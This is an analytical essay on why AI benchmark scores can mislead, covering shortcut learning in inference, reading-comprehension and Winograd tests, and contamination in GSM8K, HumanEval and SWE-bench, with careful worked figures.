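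Even a random sample can mislead if the tester draws it from too narrow a space. A faulty version of Levesque's pamphlet for adding two numbers could use the rule of carrying 1 into a column only if the two digits in the next column to the right add up to 10 or more. For 147 + 291, this rule gives 438, which is correct. For 147 + 255, it gives 302 instead of 402, because 4 + 5 is only 9 and the rule leaves out the 1 carried over from 7 + 5.

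The rule fails whenever a column adds up to exactly 9 and the column to its right adds up to 10 or more. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more, so the chance of this at any place is 0.10 × 0.45, or 4.5 percent. Numbers below 1,000 have two such places, and the error cannot start at both, so the rule gets 91 percent of these sums right, and a smaller share when the numbers are longer.

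| Random numbers with up to | Sums the faulty rule gets right |
|---|---|
| 3 digits | 91% |
| 10 digits | 65% |
| 20 digits | 40% |
| 100 digits | 0.8% |

On a benchmark of 1,000 random sums of numbers below 1,000, this rule would score about 910. By the bound, a system that gets at most half of such sums right would have less than 1 chance in 10^27 of scoring above 750. The bound is correct, and the rule does get most sums of this size right, but the bound doesn't support the conclusion that the system can add. Ten thousand more sums of the same size would only make the tester more confident. A few sums of hundred-digit numbers would almost certainly expose the rule, and so would short sums chosen so that a column adding up to 9 receives a carry.

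Small language models have used almost the same shortcut. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write an answer one digit at a time from left to right, so they produce the first digit before the later ones. On random sums of two three-digit numbers, the models got the first digit right 95 to 98 percent of the time. They often got it wrong when the middle digits added up to 9, as if they were looking only one column ahead and guessing when that did not settle the carry. The models did worse with four numbers, where the carry can be as large as 3 and looking one column ahead settles it less often.

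### Lookup and shortcuts on the three views

The size argument gives defenders of the behavioural view a practical answer to Block. If a machine replies sensibly for an hour to a judge who can ask anything, and nobody is feeding it answers, they can conclude without looking inside that it is not relying on a complete list. They cannot conclude from this alone that the machine is intelligent, and Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not every possible one. For example, the limit on storage does not rule out Block's imagined computer that predicts a person's replies by tracking particles, because it solves the same equations repeatedly however long the conversation lasts.

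Block, writing as NedBlock, agreed that "of course the machine is impossible", but he can concede this practical point and keep his view. For anyone who shares that view, a compact shortcut is a more realistic worry than the lookup machine, because it fits on any computer and can pass a narrow test. But a behaviourist will agree that the faulty pamphlet cannot add, because it gives wrong answers. The two views disagree only about a system that would get everything right.

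Block's example does not show that programmers can always fake intelligence with a bag of tricks, though McDermott complains that it has led many people to believe this. The table works by covering every possibility, which no bag of tricks does. How far tricks can go depends on the test. On the validity-argument view, Shieber's bound supports only the inference from a test's items to the population they were drawn from. Most language benchmarks consist of short questions of a single type, often with a few answers to choose from, so they are much more like three-digit sums than like an hour of unrestricted conversation.

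## Language tests passed on clues in the questions

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the late 2010s many researchers considered it a good test of understanding. The language researcher Yoav Goldberg suggested in 2017 that solving it perfectly "entails human level understanding of language". Each item pairs a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field," with a second sentence, the hypothesis. "There are animals outdoors" follows from this premise (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral).

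The relation is between the premise and the hypothesis, so a system that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always guesses the most common class. In 2018 two teams tested this by hiding the premise.

### Answers from one sentence

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested two of the largest inference sets in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. SNLI, from Stanford, has about 550,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions. MultiNLI takes its premises from a wider range of sources, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations. They trained a simple text classifier, based on words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It classified 67 percent of the SNLI test items correctly, although the most common class made up only 34 percent. On MultiNLI it classified about 53 percent correctly, and the most common class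 made up 35 percent.

The clues came from how people wrote the items. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis of each class, and they found quick ways to do it. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Negating a premise is an easy way to contradict it, so words like "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph. To write a neutral sentence, workers often added a purpose, as in selling sticks "to help provide for her family", which made neutral hypotheses longer. The item about the dogs was the example in the workers' instructions, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment.

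Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same control on ten datasets. On six of them, their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it scored 86.6 percent without the premises, while the best published system had scored 80.6 percent with them. Poliak and colleagues note that some of this could be legitimate. For example, one hypothesis in that dataset says that a judge was aware of a dismissal, and anyone who knows what judges do would guess that it is true, using knowledge of the world rather than inference from a premise. On the other four datasets, the classifier did no better than guessing the most common label, so the fault is avoidable.

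These results show that a system could score 67 percent on SNLI without inference, but they do not show that the leading systems worked this way. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those their classifier had got right ("easy") and those it had got wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading systems scored 86.5 percent overall, 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems relied heavily on the clues. The drop supports this, but a system that used only the classifier's clues would have got every hard item wrong, so the best system was also using information from the premise.

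Similar controls gave similar results on other kinds of test. Poliak and colleagues describe a task in which the system reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. In 2017 researchers got the best results at the time by ignoring the story and comparing the writing style of the endings. In tests that combine language with pictures, systems wrote plausible captions without being given the image and answered questions about a film without being given the film.

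### Word overlap and the HANS set

A system could use the premise just by checking how many of its words reappear in the hypothesis. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge," and contains all of its content words. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains them too, but does not entail it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems were answering "entailment" whenever the words matched. Among the MultiNLI training items whose hypotheses used only words from the premise, 2,158 fitted this rule and only 261 went against it.

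The researchers built a test set called HANS, also the name of von Osten's horse, to expose this rule and two narrower versions of it. It has 30,000 items made from 30 sentence templates. The rule being tested gives the right answer on half of the items and the wrong answer on the rest. They tested four systems trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best. BERT scored 84 percent on MultiNLI and at least 95 percent on the HANS items where the rules give the right answer.

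| Rule: assume entailment if the hypothesis is ... | An item on which the rule misleads | BERT's accuracy on such items |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 16% |

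Guessing between entailment and non-entailment would give 50 percent, so BERT's 4 percent is strong evidence that it was following a wrong rule. A score near 50 would have shown only that the items were too hard for it. People's scores strengthen that evidence. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI and averaged 76 percent, but they did about equally well on items where the rules work (75 percent) and items where the rules mislead (77 percent). Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

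McCoy and colleagues then tested whether BERT was unable to do better or its training data had not required it to. They added 30,000 items built from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8 percent, and BERT got nearly everything right. To check whether it had memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some types of sentence left out. BERT did well on some of the missing types, such as sentences beginning with "probably" or "certainly". But when they left out the passives that do entail their hypotheses, it got all of those wrong. The passives still in the training data were all cases of non-entailment, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, treating passives as a sign of non-entailment.

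Earlier research had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects well enough to make verbs agree. BERT still got every item wrong when the hypothesis only swapped the two, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor." McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute this failure more to the training set than to the model. BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, but training on MultiNLI did little to make it use that information.

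### Arguments and the word "not"

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), by Ivan Habernal and colleagues, introduced a test of whether systems can follow an argument. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the system has to choose the unstated assumption that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. A simple language model did no better than chance on the test questions, and Habernal and colleagues wrote that the task "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases".

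BERT reached 77 percent in the best of 20 training runs, three points below the average for people untrained in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because nothing in the training covered how search engines relate to monopolies. When they trained BERT on the pairs of assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, its best score was still 71 percent.

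The strongest single clue was the word "not". In 64 percent of the items it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that one was right 61 percent of the time. Someone who used this clue where possible and guessed elsewhere would get

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.57

or 57 percent. On the test questions alone the clue was right only 52 percent of the time, so it was almost useless there. People often tell this story as if BERT had simply looked for "not", but that rule would not get anyone to 71 percent. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler systems did and had picked up subtler combinations of words.

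To remove all such clues, the researchers added a reversed version of every item. In one item, the claim became "Google is a harmful monopoly", the reason stayed the same, and the right and wrong assumptions switched places. A model that picks the same assumption in both versions, whatever words prompt the choice, gets one right and one wrong, so it scores 50 percent overall. BERT averaged 50 percent on the balanced set, and its best run scored 53 percent.

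Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their experiment supports this for a BERT trained on the original 1,210 items, a small set from which it had learned clues instead. The experiment does not show whether the same model could have learned to follow arguments from better examples, which HANS had shown to be a separate question.

### A distracting sentence

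Reading comprehension tests had a similar weakness. SQuAD, from Stanford, contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a phrase in the paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that systems were picking a phrase of the right type near words that matched the question.

Jia and Liang tested this by adding a sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asks for the quarterback who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph says it was John Elway. They added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." This doesn't change the correct answer, but a leading system changed its answer to Jeff Dean. A program made most of these sentences by altering the names, numbers and adjectives in the question, inserting a fake answer and turning the result into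 a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

Across 16 published systems, the average score fell from 75 to 36 on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. This somewhat exaggerates the systems' weakness, because Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences per question and counted only the one that lowered the score most. People lost 13 points under the same procedure, partly because someone who answers the same question five times has more chances to make a mistake. In a fairer comparison, using one randomly chosen sentence, the systems averaged about 47, a loss of 29 points, while people lost 3.4.

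### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that all these failures, and many in image recognition, had a common cause. In their simplest example, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted these pictures correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. It learned to use position, and did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere.

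Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. This catches systems that have only memorised their training examples, but not systems that use a shortcut, because the test items contain the same accidental regularity as the training items. Adding more items of the same kind does not help, just as sums of short numbers never exposed the faulty rule for carrying. Geirhos and colleagues therefore want testers to use data that differ systematically from the training data, so that the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. HANS is a test of this kind.

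Geirhos and colleagues also explain that the shortcuts surprised people because we tend to assume a system that matches human performance does the task in the same way. Experimenters once discovered that rats they had credited with distinguishing subtle shades of colour on the walls of a maze were smelling the paint. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan warned in 1903 against explaining an animal's behaviour by higher mental processes when simpler ones would do. Geirhos and colleagues adapt his warning into a rule that nobody should credit a machine with a high-level ability if shortcut learning is an adequate explanation.

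This is a sensible starting point, but "adequate" has to mean that someone has identified a shortcut and shown that it would produce the score. Otherwise, anyone could use the rule to explain away any success. They also make a riskier recommendation, that a good test of this kind should be one on which most current models do badly. Choosing tests this way helps find faults, but the results cannot show how often models fail in general, because the tester has discarded the tests that the models passed.

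### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, who devised the Summation Room, tried to design a test without such clues years before most of these experiments. In 2010 he proposed using pairs of sentences like a pair Terry Winograd had published in 1972. The first sentence in Winograd's pair is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second has "advocated" instead of "feared".

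The system has to say who "they" are. In the first sentence they are the councilmen and in the second the demonstrators, and readers seem to know this from what they know about councils, protests and permits. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell the history of the test. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had developed it with Levesque. They list six conditions that a pair must meet:

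- The sentences are identical except for a word or two.
- Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
- The pronoun naturally refers to a different noun phrase in each.
- The kinds of thing involved do not give the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" breaks this rule, since pills can't be pregnant.
- Words that often occur together do not give it away either. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" breaks this one, since racing cars and "fast" go together.
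- Both sentences sound natural and are easy to understand, ideally so easy that a reader would not notice that the pronoun is ambiguous.

The pairing is clever because a rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the nearer noun", gives the same answer to both sentences and so is right about exactly one of them. Niven and Kao later used the same idea in their mirror images.

Pairs that met all the conditions were hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences. For several years the set looked like a good test. In a 2016 competition on similar pronoun problems, the best of six systems answered 58 percent correctly. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) reports that the company Nuance offered $25,000 for near-human accuracy and withdrew the prize in 2018 because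 nobody had won it.

Scores then rose quickly. A 2018 system that searched the web for relevant knowledge reached 57.1 percent on the full set, and another from that year, based on a language model, reached 63.7 percent. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues got 72.5 percent with BERT. By November a system built on RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, had reached 90.1 percent. People had scored about 92 percent on a sample of the same sentences. The RoBERTa system had first been trained on WinoGrande, a collection of roughly 44,000 similar sentences written by crowd workers.

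### Half a sentence, and both twins

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, asked whether this progress was real. They trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande in the same way and tested it on the original sentences, then on two cut-down versions that nobody should be able to answer. Levesque's best-known sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." One version kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The other removed both possible answers, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In each case, the system still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

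They also changed the scoring so that a system earned a point only if it got both sentences of a pair right. Random guessing gets both right with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so its expected score falls from 50 to 25 percent. A system that always chooses the nearer noun gets one sentence of every pair right, so its score falls from 50 percent to zero.

| What RoBERTa saw | Sentences right (guessing: 50%) | Pairs right (guessing: 25%) |
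|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| The sentence without the two candidates | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |

The 136 pairs had met Levesque's conditions and passed expert review, yet the damaged sentences still contained clues. Other researchers had already identified 37 sentences that can be answered from simple word associations. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs, not trees. But these clues explain only a modest part of the high score. Without those 37 sentences, RoBERTa still got 79.1 percent of pairs right, nearly the same as before. It also did far worse on damaged sentences than on whole ones.

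The percentages also show that the system's 28 errors were in 28 different pairs. In each of those pairs, it must have chosen the same candidate for both sentences, as if the changed word made no difference.

Training on WinoGrande was the more serious worry. One of Levesque's pairs requires knowing that a steel ball can crash through a table, and one WinoGrande sentence includes the fact that steel is harder than wood. A system could learn that fact in training without learning anything about styrofoam. Elazar and colleagues argue that there is far too much common sense to learn this way, so a fair test should use models that have not been trained on the task.

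They therefore gave six untrained models sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___" and compared the probabilities of "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, all six got fewer than 25 percent of the pairs right, which is worse than chance. This suggests that the models often preferred one word whichever object the sentence was about. Elazar and colleagues concluded that all the models performed randomly.

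The results on Levesque's own pairs do not support such a broad conclusion. Four of the six models scored near or below 25 percent, but the larger version of RoBERTa got 47.8 percent of the pairs right and ALBERT-xxlarge, the best of the six, got 57.6 percent. ALBERT-xxlarge still got 54.8 percent when sentences that could be answered by simple association were left out. Elazar and colleagues set these results aside because the original pairs contain more clues than WinoGrande. But WinoGrande's makers had used RoBERTa to remove easily classified sentences, which made the set harder for models of this type, and Kocijan and colleagues found some of its sentences poorly written or hard to understand. GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, reached 88.3 percent on Levesque's sentences without such training, although its training text contained some of the questions.

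### What the designers concluded

Several people had warned the designers. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one narrow type of sentence and no progress on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his 2019 system.

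Kocijan and colleagues accept that the critics were right. They had wanted a test that was easy for people, easy to score and an adequate measure of common sense, and say they achieved only the first two aims. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people seem to use it for that. They now call this assumption a mistake, since a machine may use another method.

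The test was also too narrow. Its sentences cover sizes, positions and feelings, but hardly any require reasoning about what one person thinks another knows, and none involve ethical choices. The designers had considered asking systems to explain their answers, but left this out because nobody knew how to score the explanations. Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense adequately. They suggest giving systems long documents and open-ended questions, or having a person probe them interactively, which would bring back much of what made the Turing test hard to score.

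Their evidence that the systems lacked common sense came mostly from other tasks. Language models gave absurd answers to simple questions about everyday life, and systems that interpreted video often failed to recognize what was happening. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the test failed because its scores did not agree with other measures of the same construct. This is a good reason to distrust a 90 percent score from 2019, but it does not show that later systems, which do much better on those other measures, also lack common sense.

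### The same controls on later models

The experiments described so far tested models published between 2016 and 2021, such as BERT and RoBERTa. These models had at most a few billion parameters, and most learned each task from a training set made for it. Later models behave differently on some of the same controls.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on sentences of the same three types as HANS, without giving it examples. *UNMASK* (2026) trained BERT afresh on inference data and tested it on HANS itself.

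| Rule that misleads | BERT, 2019 | BERT, retrained for *UNMASK* | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise | 16% | 10% | 100% |
| Unbroken run of words | 4% | 1% | 74% |
| Complete grammatical unit | 16% | 5% | 80% |

So models trained in the old way still have this weakness. *UNMASK*'s best method of discouraging shortcuts raised BERT's figures to 55, 19 and 35 percent. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), baseline models trained on inference data answered "entailment" for 94.7 percent of the HANS items, although that is the correct answer for only half of them. GPT-4 did not rely on the crudest rule. But it did about 20 points worse on the second type when the rule led to the wrong answer than when it led to the right one, and its accuracy was 54 percent on a set of items about negation, compared with 86 percent on ordinary items.

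*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) nearly repeats the missing-premise control on newer models. It deleted all the nouns from inference items and measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remained. Without the nouns, a reader may be unable to tell who did something or what they did it to.

| Model | MultiNLI | RTE, an older inference set | ANLI, written to fool models |
|---|---|---|---|
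| GPT-4o | 56% | 48% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 37% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 17% | 23% |

GPT-4o, for example, got 81.5 percent of the intact MultiNLI items right and about 61 percent of those without nouns, while random guessing would get 33 percent. The 61 percent figure is corrected for the model's growing tendency to give the same answer to every item. Mistral Large 3's figures are not corrected for this and are probably too low.

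These results are harder to interpret than the earlier ones. A sentence without nouns still has its verbs and negations, and a careful person could sometimes work out the answer from them. The models may also have seen these old public datasets in training and recognised the items from the remaining words. Either way, a high score on MultiNLI is still weak evidence that a model inferred the answers, even if it was able to. All three models lost most of their advantage on ANLI. One would hope for this result from a set designed to resist shortcuts, but its items may also depend more on particular names and facts.

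None of the three was among the strongest models of late 2026, and results on old inference sets are weak evidence of whether those models take shortcuts on harder tests. The control is easy to run on any of them. To check a multiple-choice benchmark, a tester can show the model only the answer options. If the benchmark has pictures, she can leave them out.

### Were the tests too narrow?

Someone who holds the behavioural view can say that all these systems failed in their behaviour. BERT labelled "The doctor saw the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer saw the doctor", an error that could be found without looking inside the model. If understanding is a capacity that covers every such sentence, BERT lacked it, and the mistake was to judge that capacity from items that nearly all fitted the same rule. The remedy is a wider range of test items, including pairs like Levesque's and sentences on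 which known shortcuts give the wrong answer.

On the inner-process view, this is too hopeful. Levesque and his colleagues knew about word associations, wrote rules to exclude them and had experts check the sentences, yet systems still reached 90 percent by what the designers consider the wrong means. A tester can only exclude the shortcuts she has thought of. Even the best test might be passable by a method nobody has imagined, so she should want to know how the system gets its answers.

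The history gives this worry some support, but it also shows that controls make shortcuts less effective. A system can get two thirds of SNLI right from the hypothesis alone, but that method fails on HANS, as does the overlap rule that works on MultiNLI. A fixed preference for one noun scores zero under twin scoring. A shortcut that passed all these controls would have to respond to word order, grammar and small changes of meaning in much the way that a competent reader does. Examining a system's internals can also mislead, since BERT probably had the information about subjects and objects that it needed but did not use it.

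On the validity-argument view, SNLI scores are better compared with the 67 percent that a word-counting program gets without access to the premise. The usual comparison was with guessing, at 34 percent, which made a score of 86.5 percent look like near-mastery.

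## Remembered answers, tuning and what new problems show

Even a test with no clues in its questions is easy for a system that was trained on the answers. Developers often try to prevent this contamination by filtering test questions out of the training data, but the filters can miss reworded copies. Outsiders can rarely inspect the data, but they can write new questions that match the old ones and see whether a model's score drops.

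### New problems in the style of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They hired people to write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote others that took a given number of steps to solve. The team removed any problem that a second person answered differently, then removed more until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems, which they called GSM1k.

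A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if its problems were harder than those in GSM8K, so the team checked how closely the two sets matched. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one in 21.8 percent of attempts, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. People asked to solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two models trained before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets, but this is a weak check because models of that generation could solve very few word problems.

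The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points. That is too much to be chance, since with sets of this size a model that could solve 80 percent of either kind of problem would rarely show a gap of more than 3 points. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families, whatever their size, did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation, but that likelihood accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drops.

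Even the models with large drops had not simply memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models may have avoided such drops because their developers filtered the data better, or because they could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model can have an ability even when contamination makes its score unreliable evidence of that ability.

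### Models that recite the test

By late 2026 some models could write out whole test sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which continue whatever text they are given. Testers usually show such a model a few solved problems, then a new one, and cut it off after its answer. The researchers instead let the models keep writing. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next four problems in the test, in order, with the official solutions. None of this text was in the prompt, yet the model even reproduced a misspelling, "examble".

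ERNIE recited 96 percent of HumanEval and 80 percent of GSM8K in this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9 percent and under 1 percent. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This correction is harsh, because a model that can recite a problem may also be able to solve it. On GSM8K it cut ERNIE's score from 91.2 to 17.2. But ERNIE had recited 80.1 percent of the problems, so its corrected score could not have been higher than 19.9. It got 86 percent of the unrecited problems right, and 92 percent of the recited ones. If it had got 86 percent of both right, its original score would have been about 86 instead of 91, so reciting may have added about 5 points, rather than the 74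 that the correction removed. The 86 percent could itself be too high, since ERNIE may have memorised problems that it did not recite.

### A coding benchmark that rewarded memory

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software. A model receives the description and the code as it was at the time, and its changes must pass hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after engineers checked every task, and it became a standard measure of coding ability.

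OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned the benchmark that February. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original programmers' fix, or exact details of the task, for at least some problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

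These two defects are worse together. If a task is nearly impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced an option that the tests required but the description left out.

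The faulty problems number about 82, or 16 percent of the benchmark. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the top score had reached 97 percent by September 2026, or only 15 failures. If the tests had not changed, the best system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 problems that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. Some of those passes may reflect skill at guessing what a programmer would name things. Even so, 97 percent is harder to believe than 84 percent, the score for solving every problem except the faulty ones.

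Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much familiarity with the code helped. They renamed and rearranged the code without changing what it did, and the success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes did not lower success on tasks newer than the models, so they probably had not made the tasks much harder in themselves. However, the models did need more steps on the new tasks.

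Remembering answers seems to help most on the hardest problems, which are also the ones that impress people most. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it judged contaminated and recalculated the results of the ten best systems. Every system lost more than a fifth of its success rate on tasks that take a person one to four hours, but less than a tenth on shorter tasks.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026, after an audit estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. New tasks reduce the risk of contamination but can still have bad tests.

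### Problems with dates on them

Programming contests regularly supply new problems. LiveCodeBench collects these with their dates, so a tester can compare a model's results on contests held before and after the model's training data ends. A drop on the later contests could mean that the model had memorised older solutions, or that the newer contests were harder. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns about this for any comparison between an older benchmark and a newer one.

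*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) deals with the problem by adding control models whose training data ends after the last contest. For them, none of the problems is new, so any drop in their scores reflects difficulty:

estimated leakage = (model's older score − newer score) − (controls' older score − newer score)

If a model falls from 60 to 45 percent while the controls fall from 70 to 62, the estimated effect of leakage is 15 − 8 = 7 points. For one version of DeepSeek-V3 the estimate was 5.1 points, but the error range ran from −1.3 to 11.5, and the gaps were larger around dates unrelated to the model's training. The researchers therefore do not claim to have found leakage.

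The protection is also temporary. The latest version of LiveCodeBench includes problems only up to April 2025, so it contains nothing new for a model trained on later text.

### Training for the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for a type of question without showing it any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and do not regard it as malpractice. For example, some developers add question-and-answer exercises to the training text, and others choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores.

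The three researchers compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. Newer models often had more computation behind them, so the researchers allowed for that with the formula

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which models begin to score better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The lead was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K.

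They then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they trained only the older models this way, those models gained 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, so the extra practice was enough to produce leads of the size first observed.

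Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for newer models' lead on MMLU. The newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers removed the list of options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Two other benchmarks normally use that method, and on those the newer models led only after the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, by 11 or 12 points. A model that had memorised the answers would presumably have done well in either format, so the newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

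For MMLU this amounts to test-gaming, since skill at choosing between A, B, C and D is of little use outside exams. GSM8K is harder to judge. Practice with word problems may well make a model better at word problems it hasn't been tested on, and someone who wants word problems solved today is right to prefer the newer model. The experiment shows that older models could catch up if given the same practice, but not that they could already do what the newer ones did.

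Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training models for a test to training runners for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone do so rather than banning it. The researchers doubt that anyone can detect or prevent training for the test, so they similarly propose giving all models the same preparation before comparing them.

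### When rankings survive

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes Moritz Hardt calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks benchmarks drove progress despite weak statistical foundations, and that their real scientific product was the ranking of models, not the scores. daily.dev's summary attributes this argument to the preface of his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025).

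The best evidence for it comes from image recognition. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure. Accuracy on the new photographs was 11 to 14 points lower, but the models stayed in almost the same order, so the old scores were still a good guide to choosing the best model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* also cites this experiment in defence of benchmarks.

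This works if whatever inflates the scores affects all the models about equally. The ImageNet models had learned from the same training photographs, but developers of language models choose their own data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt works, warns in its extract from the book that unequal exposure to similar material threatens rankings as well. ERNIE's recited answers are an extreme case. The Qwen 1.5 models also looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia until the models were given equal preparation, after which none of the three families stood out.

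A ranking of language models, then, is most informative after equal preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, until each model had the same kind of preparation. After that, the two rankings largely agreed.

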